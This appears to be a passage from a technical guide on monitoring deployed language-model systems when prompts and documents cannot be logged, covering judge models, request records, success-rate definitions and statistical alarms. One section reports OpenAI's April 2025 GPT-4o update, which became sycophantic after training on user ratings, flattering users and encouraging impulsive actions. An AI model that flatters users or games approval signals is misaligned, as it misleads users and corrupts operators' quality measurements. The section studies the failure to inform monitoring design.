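# Monitoring deployed language models when prompts and documents cannot be logged

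## Background: what can be observed when content is not kept

Monitoring a deployed language model means collecting data from the running system to find out whether it still works as intended. The organisation that runs the system (the *operator*) usually stores its *content*: the prompts users type, the documents they upload and the outputs the model returns. Some operators are not allowed to store content, and others are allowed to store it but not to let their staff read it. These operators rely instead on data about the requests: how often a request succeeds, what kinds of task users ask for, and how a second language model rates each output before the system discards it.

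### A contract-extraction system and its dashboards

*Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (Han and Jalagam, 2025) describes such a system at Box, which stores and manages documents for businesses. The system extracts structured facts from contracts. A user supplies a template of fields, each with a name, a short instruction and sometimes a data type. For "Effective Date", the instruction is to find when the contract takes effect. Software converts the PDF into text, ranks the passages by how likely they are to contain the requested fields, and passes the highest-ranked ones to a language model, which returns the values in a fixed format. To rank the passages, the system assigns fields to entity labels from spaCy, an open-source text-processing library with 18 such labels. "Effective Date" gets the label DATE, and "Parties" gets both PERSON and ORG. The monitoring also uses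 labels from this set, as *field types*, to categorize the information that users ask the system to extract.

A second language model, called a *judge* (Han and Jalagam write "grader"), then scores the extracting model's output. The judge receives everything the extracting model received, plus the extracted values. For each field, it returns a score between 0 and 1, and a corrected value if it finds an error.

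According to Han and Jalagam, privacy constraints prevent Box from logging prompts or documents to measure performance directly. Instead, the judge scores live requests, and Box watches three dashboards of *aggregates* (counts, rates or averages over many requests). The first shows the overall extraction success rate, which was 82.1% across all document types when they wrote. The second shows how often users request each field type, and Box uses it to decide which types to improve first. DATE made up 27.7% of requests, GPE (countries, cities and other political places) 21.5% and MONEY 17.5%. The third breaks the judge's quality scores down by field type. EVENT, LANGUAGE and PRODUCT fields scored 100%, while ORDINAL fields (words such as "first" or "third") scored 49.5%.

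None of these charts requires stored content. An operator can draw them from *request records*, which hold only the time, the model version, an outcome code, the field type and the judge's score for each request. Han and Jalagam do not describe the format Box uses. Request records let an operator go back and split last month's success rate by model version, which is impossible with only daily totals.

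The dashboard figures are hard to interpret because Han and Jalagam do not define "success" or give counts for the quality scores. Success could mean that the system returned some value for the field, or that the judge approved the value. A system that returned the wrong date for every contract would score 100% under the first definition and, with a competent judge, close to zero under the second. DATE, GPE and MONEY together account for 66.7% of requests, so the other fifteen labels average about 2.2% each, and a perfect score for LANGUAGE may be based on very few requests.

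### How well Box checked the judge

Because nobody reads the live documents, much depends on the judge's accuracy. Han and Jalagam tested the judge on CUAD, a public collection of more than 500 contracts in which legal experts marked 41 kinds of clause. Their extraction work used eight of these, including the parties, the governing law and several dates. They compared both the judge's values and the extractor's original values with the experts' labels.

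| Comparison on CUAD | All cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor matches expert labels | 73.3% | 61.1% |
| Judge matches expert labels | 80.5% | 76.6% |
| Judge matches extractor | 86.3% | 78.4% |

The judge was right more often than the extractor. Han and Jalagam's explanation is that checking a proposed answer is easier than finding one in a long document.

The same three numbers also limit how many errors the judge can have caught, although Han and Jalagam do not point this out. If a match means that both models gave the same value, they agreed in 86.3% of cases. The extractor was right in only 73.3% of cases, so both models gave the same wrong value in at least 13.0%. The extractor was wrong in 26.7% of cases, so the judge missed at least 13.0 / 26.7, or 49%, of the extractor's errors.

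The share of errors left uncorrected also has an upper limit. Let *b* be the share of cases where the extractor was right and the judge wrong. Then both models gave the same wrong value in 13.0% + *b* of cases, and only the judge was right in 7.2% + *b*. The two models disagreed in 13.7% of cases, so 2*b* + 7.2% can be at most 13.7%, and *b* at most 3.25%. Uncorrected errors are therefore between 49% and 61% of the total. For the hard cases, the same steps give 44% to 52%.

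These bounds are approximate because some fields hold lists, which can match partially, and because the expert labels contain mistakes, some of which Han and Jalagam found and corrected. Still, a judge that misses around half of the extractor's errors will make a system look better than it is. It might nonetheless detect a sudden rise in errors if it misses new errors at roughly the same rate as before.

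The dashboards plot the judge's 0-to-1 scores, but Han and Jalagam tested its corrected values and do not report whether low scores go with wrong answers. They do not name the model that acts as judge. They also report no check of the judge on production traffic and none by field type, so the 49.5% for ORDINAL could reflect a weak extractor or a weak judge.

CUAD may also be easier than the documents Box's customers process. Han and Jalagam measured extraction by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of extracted values that are correct with the share of correct values that the system finds. With the same model (Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024) and the same settings, F1 was 0.82 on CUAD and 0.43 on an internal set of lease contracts with over 40 fields each. They give no results for the judge on the leases. It is also unclear how an F1 of 0.43 on leases fits with a live success rate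 of 82.1%, and nobody outside Box can work this out without a definition of success.

This monitor is fairly well documented by the standards of the field. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources. Of the 78 that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

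### What operators normally do with stored content

The most basic use of logged content is reading failures. Polyzotis and Zaharia (2021), in *What can Data-Centric AI Learn from Data and ML Engineering?*, treat inspecting production data as a standard part of debugging. In the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, automated monitors of generative systems work largely from prompt-response pairs and step-by-step traces, and people then investigate problems by reading logs and traces. If Box's engineers could do this with the ORDINAL fields, they might open twenty low-scoring requests and see within minutes that the text converter had turned "1st" into "lst", which they can't tell from the 49.5% on the dashboard.

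Stored content also lets an operator rerun and re-score old traffic. Before switching to a new model, the operator can run last month's requests through both versions and compare the answers. The operator can also score the same stored answers with the current judge and a new one. If the judge changes after the old content is gone, the operator can't use that content to check whether a jump in measured quality came from the new judge or from the system itself. Some ready-made tools for this work also depend on storage. OpenAI's documentation, for example, lists its evaluations endpoint as ineligible for zero data retention, the contractual setting under which the company keeps no customer prompts or responses.

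Real requests, especially those that went wrong, also make good test cases, and teams without them have to invent some. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 practitioners at Microsoft and surveyed others. Of the survey respondents, 42.1% said their test cases depended heavily on synthetic data, often written by language models, because access to real data was limited. Synthetic data can still be useful if real usage shapes it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) describes how the design company Canva tested its search system on items generated by a language model, with characteristics based on anonymised aggregate statistics about real users. Engineers could look at every item and repeat every test. Canva still ran live experiments afterwards, and needed the synthetic tests only to show correctly whether a change made search better or worse.

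### Detecting a problem and diagnosing it

*Detecting* a problem means finding out that something has gone wrong, while *diagnosing* it means finding out what went wrong and where. If Box's success rate fell from 82% to 75% overnight, the dashboard would be enough to detect the problem. The cause could be a fault in the text converter, a change in the extracting model, a large customer with an unusual template, or the judge, and each would need a different repair.

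Diagnosis is difficult even for operators who keep everything. Naveed and colleagues found that the most frequently reported challenge was tracing a problem to its root cause across a system's components, which 31 of their 94 sources raised. Ten sources raised privacy, and six offered measures to address it, mostly access controls, compliance logs and audit trails, which govern content already captured. The review still lists as open problems how to capture prompts and responses while preserving privacy, log without mishandling personal information, and detect shifts in the data without exposing individual records.

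Engineers can partly diagnose a problem using content-free data. Polyzotis and Zaharia compare two alerts about a film-recommendation dataset. In the first, a statistical distance between training data and live data has passed a threshold. In the second, horror has replaced comedy as the most frequent value of the "genre" feature. Both are aggregates and neither exposes an individual's data, but an engineer can act on the second. Box's breakdown by field type also helps, since it at least shows engineers which fields to worry about. How much such breakdowns help depends on whether someone chose useful categories before the problem started.

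Free text makes all of this harder. The Microsoft practitioners whom Nahar and colleagues interviewed used the term "no-eyes debugging" for working out how a system behaves without access to user data. Conventional software has the same problem, but a crash usually produces an error code. A fluent wrong answer from a language model produces none, and users can type anything. Of the survey respondents, 24.8% had adopted Box's approach, in which a judge reads content that staff are not allowed to read.

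### Why operators give up content

*LLM-Redactor* (2026), an evaluation of privacy techniques, notes that prompts to commercial models routinely contain personal identifiers, details of organisations and proprietary code, and occasionally passwords, and that logged prompts may become evidence in legal proceedings. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) lists contractual limits, privacy policies and data-handling guarantees among the things that keep people from inspecting production inputs. Microsoft's practitioners also cited data-protection law and internal compliance rules. Business customers are particularly concerned about trade secrets; Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* relays a report that these companies had limited their use of advanced models to protect customers' intellectual property. OpenAI's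 *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds health data and financial records, which carry regulatory duties. A model's supplier can also change its terms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* introduced 30-day retention for those models from June 2026, and Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported in November that enterprise customers could now keep the prompts and responses on their own servers.

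### Three degrees of restriction

"We can't log content" covers quite different situations. Three degrees of restriction are worth keeping apart, because each leaves the operator with different options.

Under an *eyes-off* arrangement, software may store and process content but people may not read it. In the study by Nahar and colleagues, one Microsoft team has a judge score live conversations that nobody on the team can open, and plots the results on a daily chart. OpenAI's Private Retention setting, formerly called "Eyes Off", keeps customer content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

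Under *zero retention*, software may score content while it handles the request, but nobody keeps the content afterwards. Box's monitoring works this way. Zero retention is stricter than the similarly named "zero data retention", which is a promise by the *provider*, the company that supplies the model. OpenAI defines zero data retention as not retaining prompts or model responses after it has processed a request. An operator who buys this setting can still keep its own copy of everything, which zero retention rules out.

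Under *sealed processing*, the operator cannot read content even while its own machines process it. The computation runs in a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps data unreadable to whoever runs the machine. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* uses this design for AI requests from Apple devices, and it gives Apple's own reliability engineers no privileged access. Most importantly for monitoring, the system has no general-purpose logging, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance and audited may leave the machine (Apple, quoted in Gruber, 2024). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* extends the same requirements to servers in Google's cloud.

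Google has built a stricter version for analytics, described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025). Devices upload encrypted data, and a language model inside the sealed hardware can sort free text into categories. The operator sees no individual entries, only aggregates with random noise added under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data (here, a single upload) can change a published result. Unlike Apple's design, Google's therefore leaves no room for something like a request record to leave the sealed machine.

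| | Eyes-off | Zero retention | Sealed processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Available | Available | Available if the sealed software exports it |
| Field-type counts | Available | Available if software assigns the type during the request | Available if the sealed software assigns and exports the type |
| Judge scores | Available; a new judge can re-score old content | Available once, during the request | Available if the judge runs inside the hardware |
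| Return to an old request | Software can, people cannot | Impossible | Approved programs only, if the design stores anything |

All three signals can remain available at every degree, but as the restrictions tighten, the operator loses the ability to answer new questions about past requests. Suppose that in December Box wants to know how often customers ask for renewal terms, which no spaCy label covers. An eyes-off operator can write a new classifier and run it over November's stored requests. Under zero retention, the operator can only count requests from the day the classifier goes live. Under sealed processing, the hardware must also permit the new analysis. In Google's system, each upload carries a policy that names the programs allowed to process it and limits how many published results may draw on it.

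The table assumes that a judge may read the text, but some arrangements forbid even that. Faulkner and colleagues call this "machine eyes-off", in contrast to the more common "human eyes-off". They measured its effect on predicting whether a security filter had classified a prompt correctly, using datasets the predictor had never seen. Compared with trusting the filter every time, a large language model that read the prompts raised accuracy by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the filter and the prompting method. A small neural network that saw only noisy binary fingerprints of the prompts changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.1 points. Part of that gap comes from comparing a large model with a small one. But when the same small network received full numerical representations of the text, which can reveal much of the original wording, it gained 14.4 points on the weakest filter, against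 0.9 with the fingerprints. On the strongest filter the fingerprints did slightly better, with a gain of 3.1 points against 1.2. Under this restriction, an operator can still measure its success rate, and can count field types if the user's template supplies them, but can expect little from a judge.

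## Request records and success rates

Box's dashboards all depend on data that software records while a user's document is still in memory. Under zero retention, the operator can't recover anything the software didn't record.

### The life of one request

For example, a user sends a contract-extraction request under zero retention, uploading a lease and a template of fields. The server gives the request a random ID and records the time. It runs the extraction, checks that the answer fits the required format (the *schema*), and passes everything to the judge. Most steps add an entry to the request record. The server then returns the answer to the user and deletes the lease, the prompt and the output.

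The finished record might look like this (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "request_id": "b81e-40c7",
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:00Z",
  "model_version": "extractor-31",
  "judge_version": "judge-8",
  "attempts": 2,
  "outcome": "completed",
  "schema_valid": true,
  "input_size": "16k-32k tokens",
  "fields": [
    {"field_type": "DATE",  "value_returned": true,  "judge_score": 0.93, "user_action": "accepted"},
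    {"field_type": "ORG",   "value_returned": true,  "judge_score": 0.41, "user_action": "edited"},
    {"field_type": "MONEY", "value_returned": false, "judge_score": 0.88, "user_action": "not_viewed"}
  ]
}
```

The time is rounded to the hour and the size is a range, because exact values make it easier to match a record to a person. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.)

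The judge has to run before the operator deletes the content. If the operator delays the judge by a few minutes so that users don't have to wait, the lease sits in a queue, which is a form of storage. The judge at Box also returns corrected values, which are content, so the operator has to delete them too.

The user acts after the answer arrives, sometimes days later. To find out whether the user changed a date, software must compare the final value with the extracted one. It can do this in the user's browser, or in the customer's own account if the product saves the values there, then send back only the word "edited" with the request ID.

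Practitioners on the forum of DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, suggest further entries for request records. One reply in the thread *How do you log LLM API calls without storing user prompts?* recommends logging when the first token arrived and when the output stream ended, because total time alone doesn't show whether a response started slowly or stalled partway. It also recommends logging which model answered, in case the system switched to a fallback. Another post, *If you cannot store user prompts, what metadata is still useful*, adds the type of validation failure and the number of passages retrieved. These are practitioners' opinions, and neither thread tests how many faults such entries help find.

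### How content gets into the record

Free text is the most obvious way for confidential information to get into a request record. Box's users name their own fields, and a field named "Project Falcon break-up fee" reveals a deal, so the record should hold the label MONEY instead of the field's name. A judge's written explanation of its score is worse, because it will usually quote the document.

Error messages leak in the same way. When a schema check rejects a value, the software often puts that value in the message, so a log line might read "'Jane Doe, dismissed for theft' is not a valid date". Logging a fixed code such as `date_invalid` instead avoids this. The leak is easy to overlook. The sample code in Holloran's *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (2026) keeps prompts out of the record, but when a call fails, it saves the full exception, including any user text quoted in the message.

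Rare values can reveal content even when every entry comes from a fixed list. If the list of document types includes "surrogacy agreement" and one customer sent one request that day, the record shows what the customer was working on. Model names can also identify a company or its project, since the company may have put either in the label of its own fine-tuned model. A later section covers how small counts identify people.

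An operator could also store a hash of the prompt, a short fingerprint computed from the text, to spot repeated failures, as the original poster in the DeepLearning.AI thread was considering. Someone replied that anyone can hash a list of likely prompts and look for matches, and that the same text always gets the same hash, which links requests to each other. Short values are the easiest to recover. A century contains about 36,500 dates, so an ordinary computer can hash them all in well under a second and recover any hashed contract date. Mixing a secret key into the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but not whoever holds the key. The random request ID can't be used to guess the text or to link requests that share it.

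### What the OpenTelemetry conventions record by default

Many operators use OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for recording what software does, instead of designing a record from scratch. Each step of a request produces a *span*, which is a named entry with a start time, an end time and a list of attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets common names for the attributes of a model call. By default, software that follows the conventions should not record instructions, inputs or outputs. Operators can opt in to recording them on the span, or store them elsewhere under separate access controls and put only a reference on the span.

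OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* shows a user's request for a joke with content capture off and on. With capture off, the span contains the model name, the provider, the settings, two IDs for the trace, the response ID, 52 input tokens, 47 output tokens and the reason the model stopped. With capture on, two more attributes hold the request and the joke. OpenTelemetry's conventions also include standard attributes for evaluation scores, which can be used to record a judge's result.

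These conventions are not final. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. On 4 December, Holloran reported that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", which means names can change. He gives the capture setting's default as `NO_CONTENT`.

The capture setting does not guarantee that content stays out of storage. The text of the conventions that predates the move also allows a *hook*, which is the operator's own code that receives the full messages and can upload them. The hook is supposed to run regardless of the capture setting, even for requests whose spans the system doesn't keep. An auditor therefore has to check for hooks as well.

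Products also differ in whether they record content by default. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced traces that follow the conventions and carry latency, token counts and IDs. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) reports that the default is "Metadata only" and that an administrator can choose "Full content" in a web console, so content capture can start without a change to the operator's code. Posit's *LLM Gateway telemetry* describes a gateway that records every prompt, response and tool result unless someone turns this off.

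### Definitions of success

A success rate computed from these records can mean at least five things. Suppose one lease takes effect on 1 March, but the model returns 12 February, the signing date. Suppose another lease has no renewal date, and the model correctly returns nothing.

| Definition of success | Wrong date, confidently returned | Correctly returns nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The call completed | Success | Success |
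| The output fits the schema | Success | Failure if the schema requires a value |
| A value was returned | Success | Failure |
| The user accepted it unedited | Success unless the user notices | Success unless the user adds a value |
| The session had no failure | Depends on what counts as a failure | Depends on what counts as a failure |

The wrong date satisfies the top three definitions because none of them requires checking the answer against the lease. Naveed and colleagues call faults of this kind "silent failures", where a system stays available and returns technically valid responses but their quality falls.

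Counting returned values also penalises a model for correctly leaving a field blank, such as the renewal date of a lease that has none. A team that optimises this number may end up with a model that makes up dates. Schemas can also penalise correct blanks. Han and Jalagam's example schema requires an effective date as a text string, so a null answer would fail the check even for a contract that has no such date.

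It isn't certain which definition Box used for its 82.1%, but Han and Jalagam's comparison of text converters gives a hint. They rank the converters by the number of "successfully extracted fields" and caption their chart "Count of extracted fields". If the dashboard uses the same measure, 82.1% is the share of fields for which the system returned anything at all.

User acceptance is the only one of the five that can draw on a person's knowledge of the right answer, but it counts unedited values as accepted even if nobody looked at them. A customer who processes 500 leases overnight may never look at most of the results. If users view 2,000 of 10,000 values and edit 300 of those, 97% of all values went unedited, but only 85% of the viewed values did. The second figure is more useful, so the example record includes `not_viewed`.

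Session-level success is a much stricter measure. If each request succeeds 82.1% of the time, independently of the others, all five requests in a session succeed only 37% of the time (0.821⁵). In practice the figure would be higher because failures cluster, since a bad scan tends to spoil several requests. This measure also requires an ID that links a user's requests, and linked records reveal more about the user than separate ones.

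### Retries and abandoned requests

Even with a fixed definition, the rate depends on what the operator divides by. Box retries when the system fails to extract some fields, and includes the values it has already found in the second prompt. Suppose that 8,210 of 10,000 requests return a value at the first attempt, and that a retry rescues half of the remaining 1,790. The operator can then report any of three rates:

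- 82.1% of first attempts succeeded.
- 77.2% of all attempts succeeded (9,105 of 11,790).
- 91.1% of requests succeeded in the end (9,105 of 10,000).

Switching on retries could therefore look like a nine-point improvement or a five-point decline. The effect on accuracy may be much smaller. In Han and Jalagam's tests on CUAD, one retry raised the F1 score from 0.80 to 0.81 with one model and from 0.82 to 0.84 with another.

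The conventions favour counting whole requests. Holloran explains that one span should cover the entire operation, including automatic retries, because otherwise a rejected call followed by a successful one looks like a single fast call. An operator who also records the number of attempts, as in the example record, can calculate all three rates.

Abandoned requests are easier to mishandle, because leaving them out can raise the success rate when the service gets worse. Suppose that 8,210 requests succeed, 1,290 fail, and users close the window on another 500 before the answer arrives. If the operator leaves out abandoned requests, the success rate is 86.4%. The next day the service slows down, and users also give up on 500 requests that would have failed anyway. The success rate rises to 91.2%. If the operator counts abandoned requests as failures, the rate is 82.1% on both days, and a separate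 count of abandoned requests shows the slowdown.

Sampling can also distort the success rate. To save money, many operators store only a sample of their spans, but they often keep all the errors. If a tool keeps all 1,790 failures but only a tenth of 8,210 successes, the success rate among the stored spans is 31%, while the true rate is 82%. The operator should count outcomes before sampling, or weight each stored success by ten.

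### How much the rate varies by chance

If the system counts every request, 82.1% is exactly what happened that day. The operator usually wants to know something else, namely whether the system's underlying rate has changed, and for that purpose a day's requests are a sample. With success rate *p* and *n* independent requests, the 95% interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

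For *p* = 0.821 and an assumed volume of 10,000 requests a day, this gives a margin of ±0.75 percentage points. A reading of 81.6% the next day falls within that margin, so it is very little evidence of a real change.

Comparing two periods takes more data, because both readings vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of *d*, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the operator needs about

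*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

requests in each period. For a fall of one point (*d* = 0.01) this is about 23,000, or a little over two days of traffic before the change and the same after it. Because *d* is squared, a half-point fall takes four times as many.

Breaking results down by field type leaves fewer requests in each group. A field type that makes up 2.2% of requests gets 220 a day, which widens the interval to about ±5 points. Detecting a one-point fall in its success rate would take more than a hundred days of data in each period. The formula also fails for perfect scores, where it gives an interval of zero width. If all 30 requests in a group succeed, an exact calculation shows only that the underlying rate is probably above 90%.

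These figures are valid only if requests succeed or fail independently, and fields from the same document don't. Suppose the 10,000 outcomes come from 250 leases with 40 fields each, and outcomes within a lease have a correlation of 0.1. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so the interval becomes ±1.7 points and the 23,000 becomes about 113,000. An operator who treats every field as a separate observation will raise alarms over a handful of bad scans. Grouping outcomes by request ID before calculating the interval avoids this.

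### Setting alarms

An operator who tests each day's rate against the long-run average, and raises an alarm whenever it falls outside the 95% interval, will probably get a false alarm within a month. Each day has a 5% chance of one, so the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With a separate test for each of Box's 18 labels, the operator should expect about one false alarm every day.

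Pooling all the data since a release and retesting daily is less harmful but still misleading. After 20 daily tests at a nominal 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%.

A *control chart* deals with this by using wider limits. The operator plots the daily rate and reacts only when it falls more than three standard errors from the average, which here means below 80.95% or above 83.25%. If nothing has changed, that happens about once a year. A drop from 82% to 75% would trigger the alarm on the first day, and a one-point fall would take about three days on average to trigger it. A half-point fall would take about three weeks, because the operator checks each day's rate separately and most would stay inside the limits.

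A *cumulative-sum chart* detects small, lasting falls sooner. It keeps a running total of how far each day's rate is below 82.1%, subtracts a small allowance each day (say 0.19 points), and resets the total to zero if it goes negative. The operator investigates when the total passes 1.92 points. Ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel out, but a lasting half-point fall adds about 0.31 points a day and triggers the alarm in about a week. False alarms occur about once every two and a half years.

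For a single decision, such as whether a new model version has made things worse, a *sequential test* is often quicker. Its thresholds allow for the fact that someone looks at the data continuously. In Abraham Wald's version, from the 1940s, the operator compares two hypotheses: that the rate is still 82.1%, or that it has fallen to 81.1%. Each failure adds 0.0544 to a score and each success subtracts 0.0123, which are the logarithms of how much likelier that outcome is under the second hypothesis. The operator concludes that the rate has fallen if the score reaches 2.77, and that it hasn't if the score drops to −1.56. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real fall, the test takes about 5,700 requests on average if the rate has fallen and 4,100 if it hasn't. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates needs about 9,200. (This is lower than 23,000 because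 both tests here treat the old rate as known and look only for falls.)

These rules all assume that daily variation is due to chance alone. But real traffic also differs between weekdays and weekends, and the mix of requests shifts, which the next section covers. At a million requests a day, the three-standard-error limits are only ±0.12 percentage points, so these harmless changes would constantly push the success rate outside them. It's safer to base the limits on how much the rate varied over several weeks without incidents.

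### What users' behaviour shows about quality

Edits, retries and ratings can be recorded without storing content, and they reflect the judgement of people who know what they asked for. But each can have causes other than a bad answer. A user may edit a correct date to change its format, or retry because the first answer was useful and they want the same for another lease.

Another problem with ratings is that few users give them. If 1% of users rate an answer, 10,000 requests produce 100 ratings and an interval of about ±7.5 points. More ratings would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias caused by who chooses to rate. If 82.1% of users are satisfied but dissatisfied users are four times as likely to leave a rating, only 53% of ratings will be positive. The trend could still be informative if users' readiness to rate stays the same.

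*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined implicit feedback, such as a correction in the user's next message, in two large collections of real conversations with chat systems, LMSYS and WildChat. Prompts that drew positive feedback tended to be of lower quality, so a rise in positive feedback may partly reflect a change in what users asked. According to the study's title, such feedback is noisy for training models, but training requires a more reliable signal than watching a trend does.

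*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models made a larger share of substantive improvements, as opposed to changes of style, when they received the user's complaint. If users notice faults that a language model overlooks, an operator has reason to track users' behaviour alongside a judge's scores. But the models in that study had the words of the complaint. A record that contains only "thumbs down" or "retried" loses most of that information, unless software sorts complaints into categories before their text is deleted.

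### The ChatGPT sycophancy release of April 2025

The best-documented case of a bad change getting good feedback comes from OpenAI, which has far more ratings than most operators. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before the release. Tests on fixed datasets generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the model. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI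 went ahead because of the positive signals from users.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI does not say which signals convinced it over the weekend.

The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI then used the same kind of rating to help evaluate the updated model. A model trained to earn approval will tend to get good ratings whether or not its answers have improved. The same would happen at Box if engineers tuned the extractor to reduce edits, since people are less likely to edit a plausible wrong date than a blank.

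The timing of feedback also mattered. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user can enjoy a flattering answer today and regret acting on it next month, when nobody is asking for a rating. Contract extraction has a similar delay, because a wrong renewal date may do no visible harm until the renewal.

The A/B test had no measure of sycophancy, so a larger sample would only have measured users' approval more precisely. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a launch based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. An operator that can't read its users' conversations can do both, because the testers write their own prompts.

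## Field-type distributions and changes in what users ask for

A success rate can fall because the system got worse, or because users began asking for harder things. To tell these apart, an operator has to count requests by field type and keep a separate success rate for each type. The counts and the rates both depend on how the operator sorts requests into types.

### How a request gets its type

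Box can take a field's type from the user's template. Software compares each field's description with the definitions of spaCy's 18 labels and assigns labels by similarity. Han and Jalagam don't report how often this mapping is right. In their sample template, "Parties" has two labels, so a chart that counts labels would include it twice. "Most Favored Nation", a yes/no question about whether the parties get the best terms offered to anyone else, has no label, so the chart may leave it out.

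Written rules are simpler. For example, an operator could count every field whose name contains "date" as a date field. Anyone can check this rule and apply it the same way, but it would miss "Commencement" and wrongly include "Candidate name".

Chat messages come without a template, so a language model usually classifies them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted messages by topic and found that "Practical Guidance", "Seeking Information" and "Writing" made up nearly 80% of conversations. No person read the messages, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The team classified single messages because some people keep one endless conversation that jumps between topics, one of the researchers explains in a blog post, *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*. A single message often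 lacks context, so the model also read the ten before it. The team checked the classifier against human judgments of messages from WildChat, a public collection, so nobody had to read private ones.

### Who chooses the list, and what "other" can conceal

Operators usually fix the list of types in advance, so it reflects the uses they expected. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) examined what a broad list leaves out. They classified 202,590 conversations, donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using OpenAI's list of 24 topics. They then used software to group each country's conversations by similarity, without a list. The largest group in Pakistan was Urdu–English translation (7.2% of conversations), and in Brazil it was health and wellness (9.2%). Under OpenAI's list, a question about symptoms and a question about religious practice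 can both count as "Practical Guidance".

These shares show how much one broad category can contain, but they don't describe whole countries because the participants were paid online workers. Grouping conversations this way requires stored text, so it can't be done on live traffic under zero retention. An operator could still try it on documents that some customers donate.

Requests that fit no type usually go into an "other" category, and they are rarely a random sample. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's grouping, 5–9% of conversations remained unassigned, and these were typically very short, off-topic, multilingual or full of code. New uses of a product are likely to end up in "other" too. The category can also stay the same size while its contents change completely. It helps to record separately whether no type fitted, the classifier was unsure, or the classifier crashed, because each needs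 a different fix.

### How classification errors distort the counts

Suppose a classifier labels 80% of renewal-term requests correctly (its true positive rate) and wrongly labels 5% of other requests as renewal terms (its false positive rate). The share it reports is

reported share = 0.80 × true share + 0.05 × (1 − true share)

If the true share of requests about renewal terms grows from 30% to 50%, the reported share grows from 27.5% to 42.5%, so a 20-point change appears as 15 points. Yeste and Rosso (2026) explain in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* that, if the true and false positive rates stay the same, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0.75 here.

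The differences that classifiers measure between two sets of text often don't match the differences experts find. Yeste and Rosso compared classifiers with expert labels on sentences from news articles and party manifestos. Experts found appeals to "stimulation" (excitement and novelty) 4.8 percentage points more often in manifestos than in news articles. With the main classifier at a commonly used setting, the gap was 8.5 points. With a language model, the appeals appeared 3.2 points more often in news articles.

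False positives matter most for rare types. If a type makes up 0.1% of requests, a false positive rate of 0.1% means about half the requests given that label are mislabeled, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows. The effect can be large for more common types too. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model found at least some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of 2,977 UK police incident logs, but correcting for errors found by human reviewers lowered the estimate to 5.0%.

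An operator who knows the error rates can recover the true share by reversing the formula, since (42.5% − 5%) / 0.75 = 50%. But if error rates differ between the groups being compared, the correction can make the comparison less accurate. In Yeste and Rosso's tests, it inflated differences by up to 3.9 times. With many types, the operator also needs to know how often each true type receives each label, which for 18 types means a table of 324 entries. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests merging rare categories when there are too few labelled examples to fill the table.

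A new version of the classifier can shift the counts even if users' requests stay the same. Under zero retention the operator can't relabel last month's requests, so it should run both versions on the same traffic for a while and compare their counts.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

Suppose an operator has its own field type for renewal terms and receives requests only for renewal terms and dates. Last month, 70% of requests were for dates and 30% were for renewal terms. This month, the split is 50% each. Four measures describe this change, where *q* is a type's old share, *p* is its new share, *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, and *n* is the number of requests this month.

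| Measure | Formula, summed over types | 70/30 to 50/50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared statistic | *n* × Σ (*p* − *q*)² / *q* | 1,905 for 10,000 requests |
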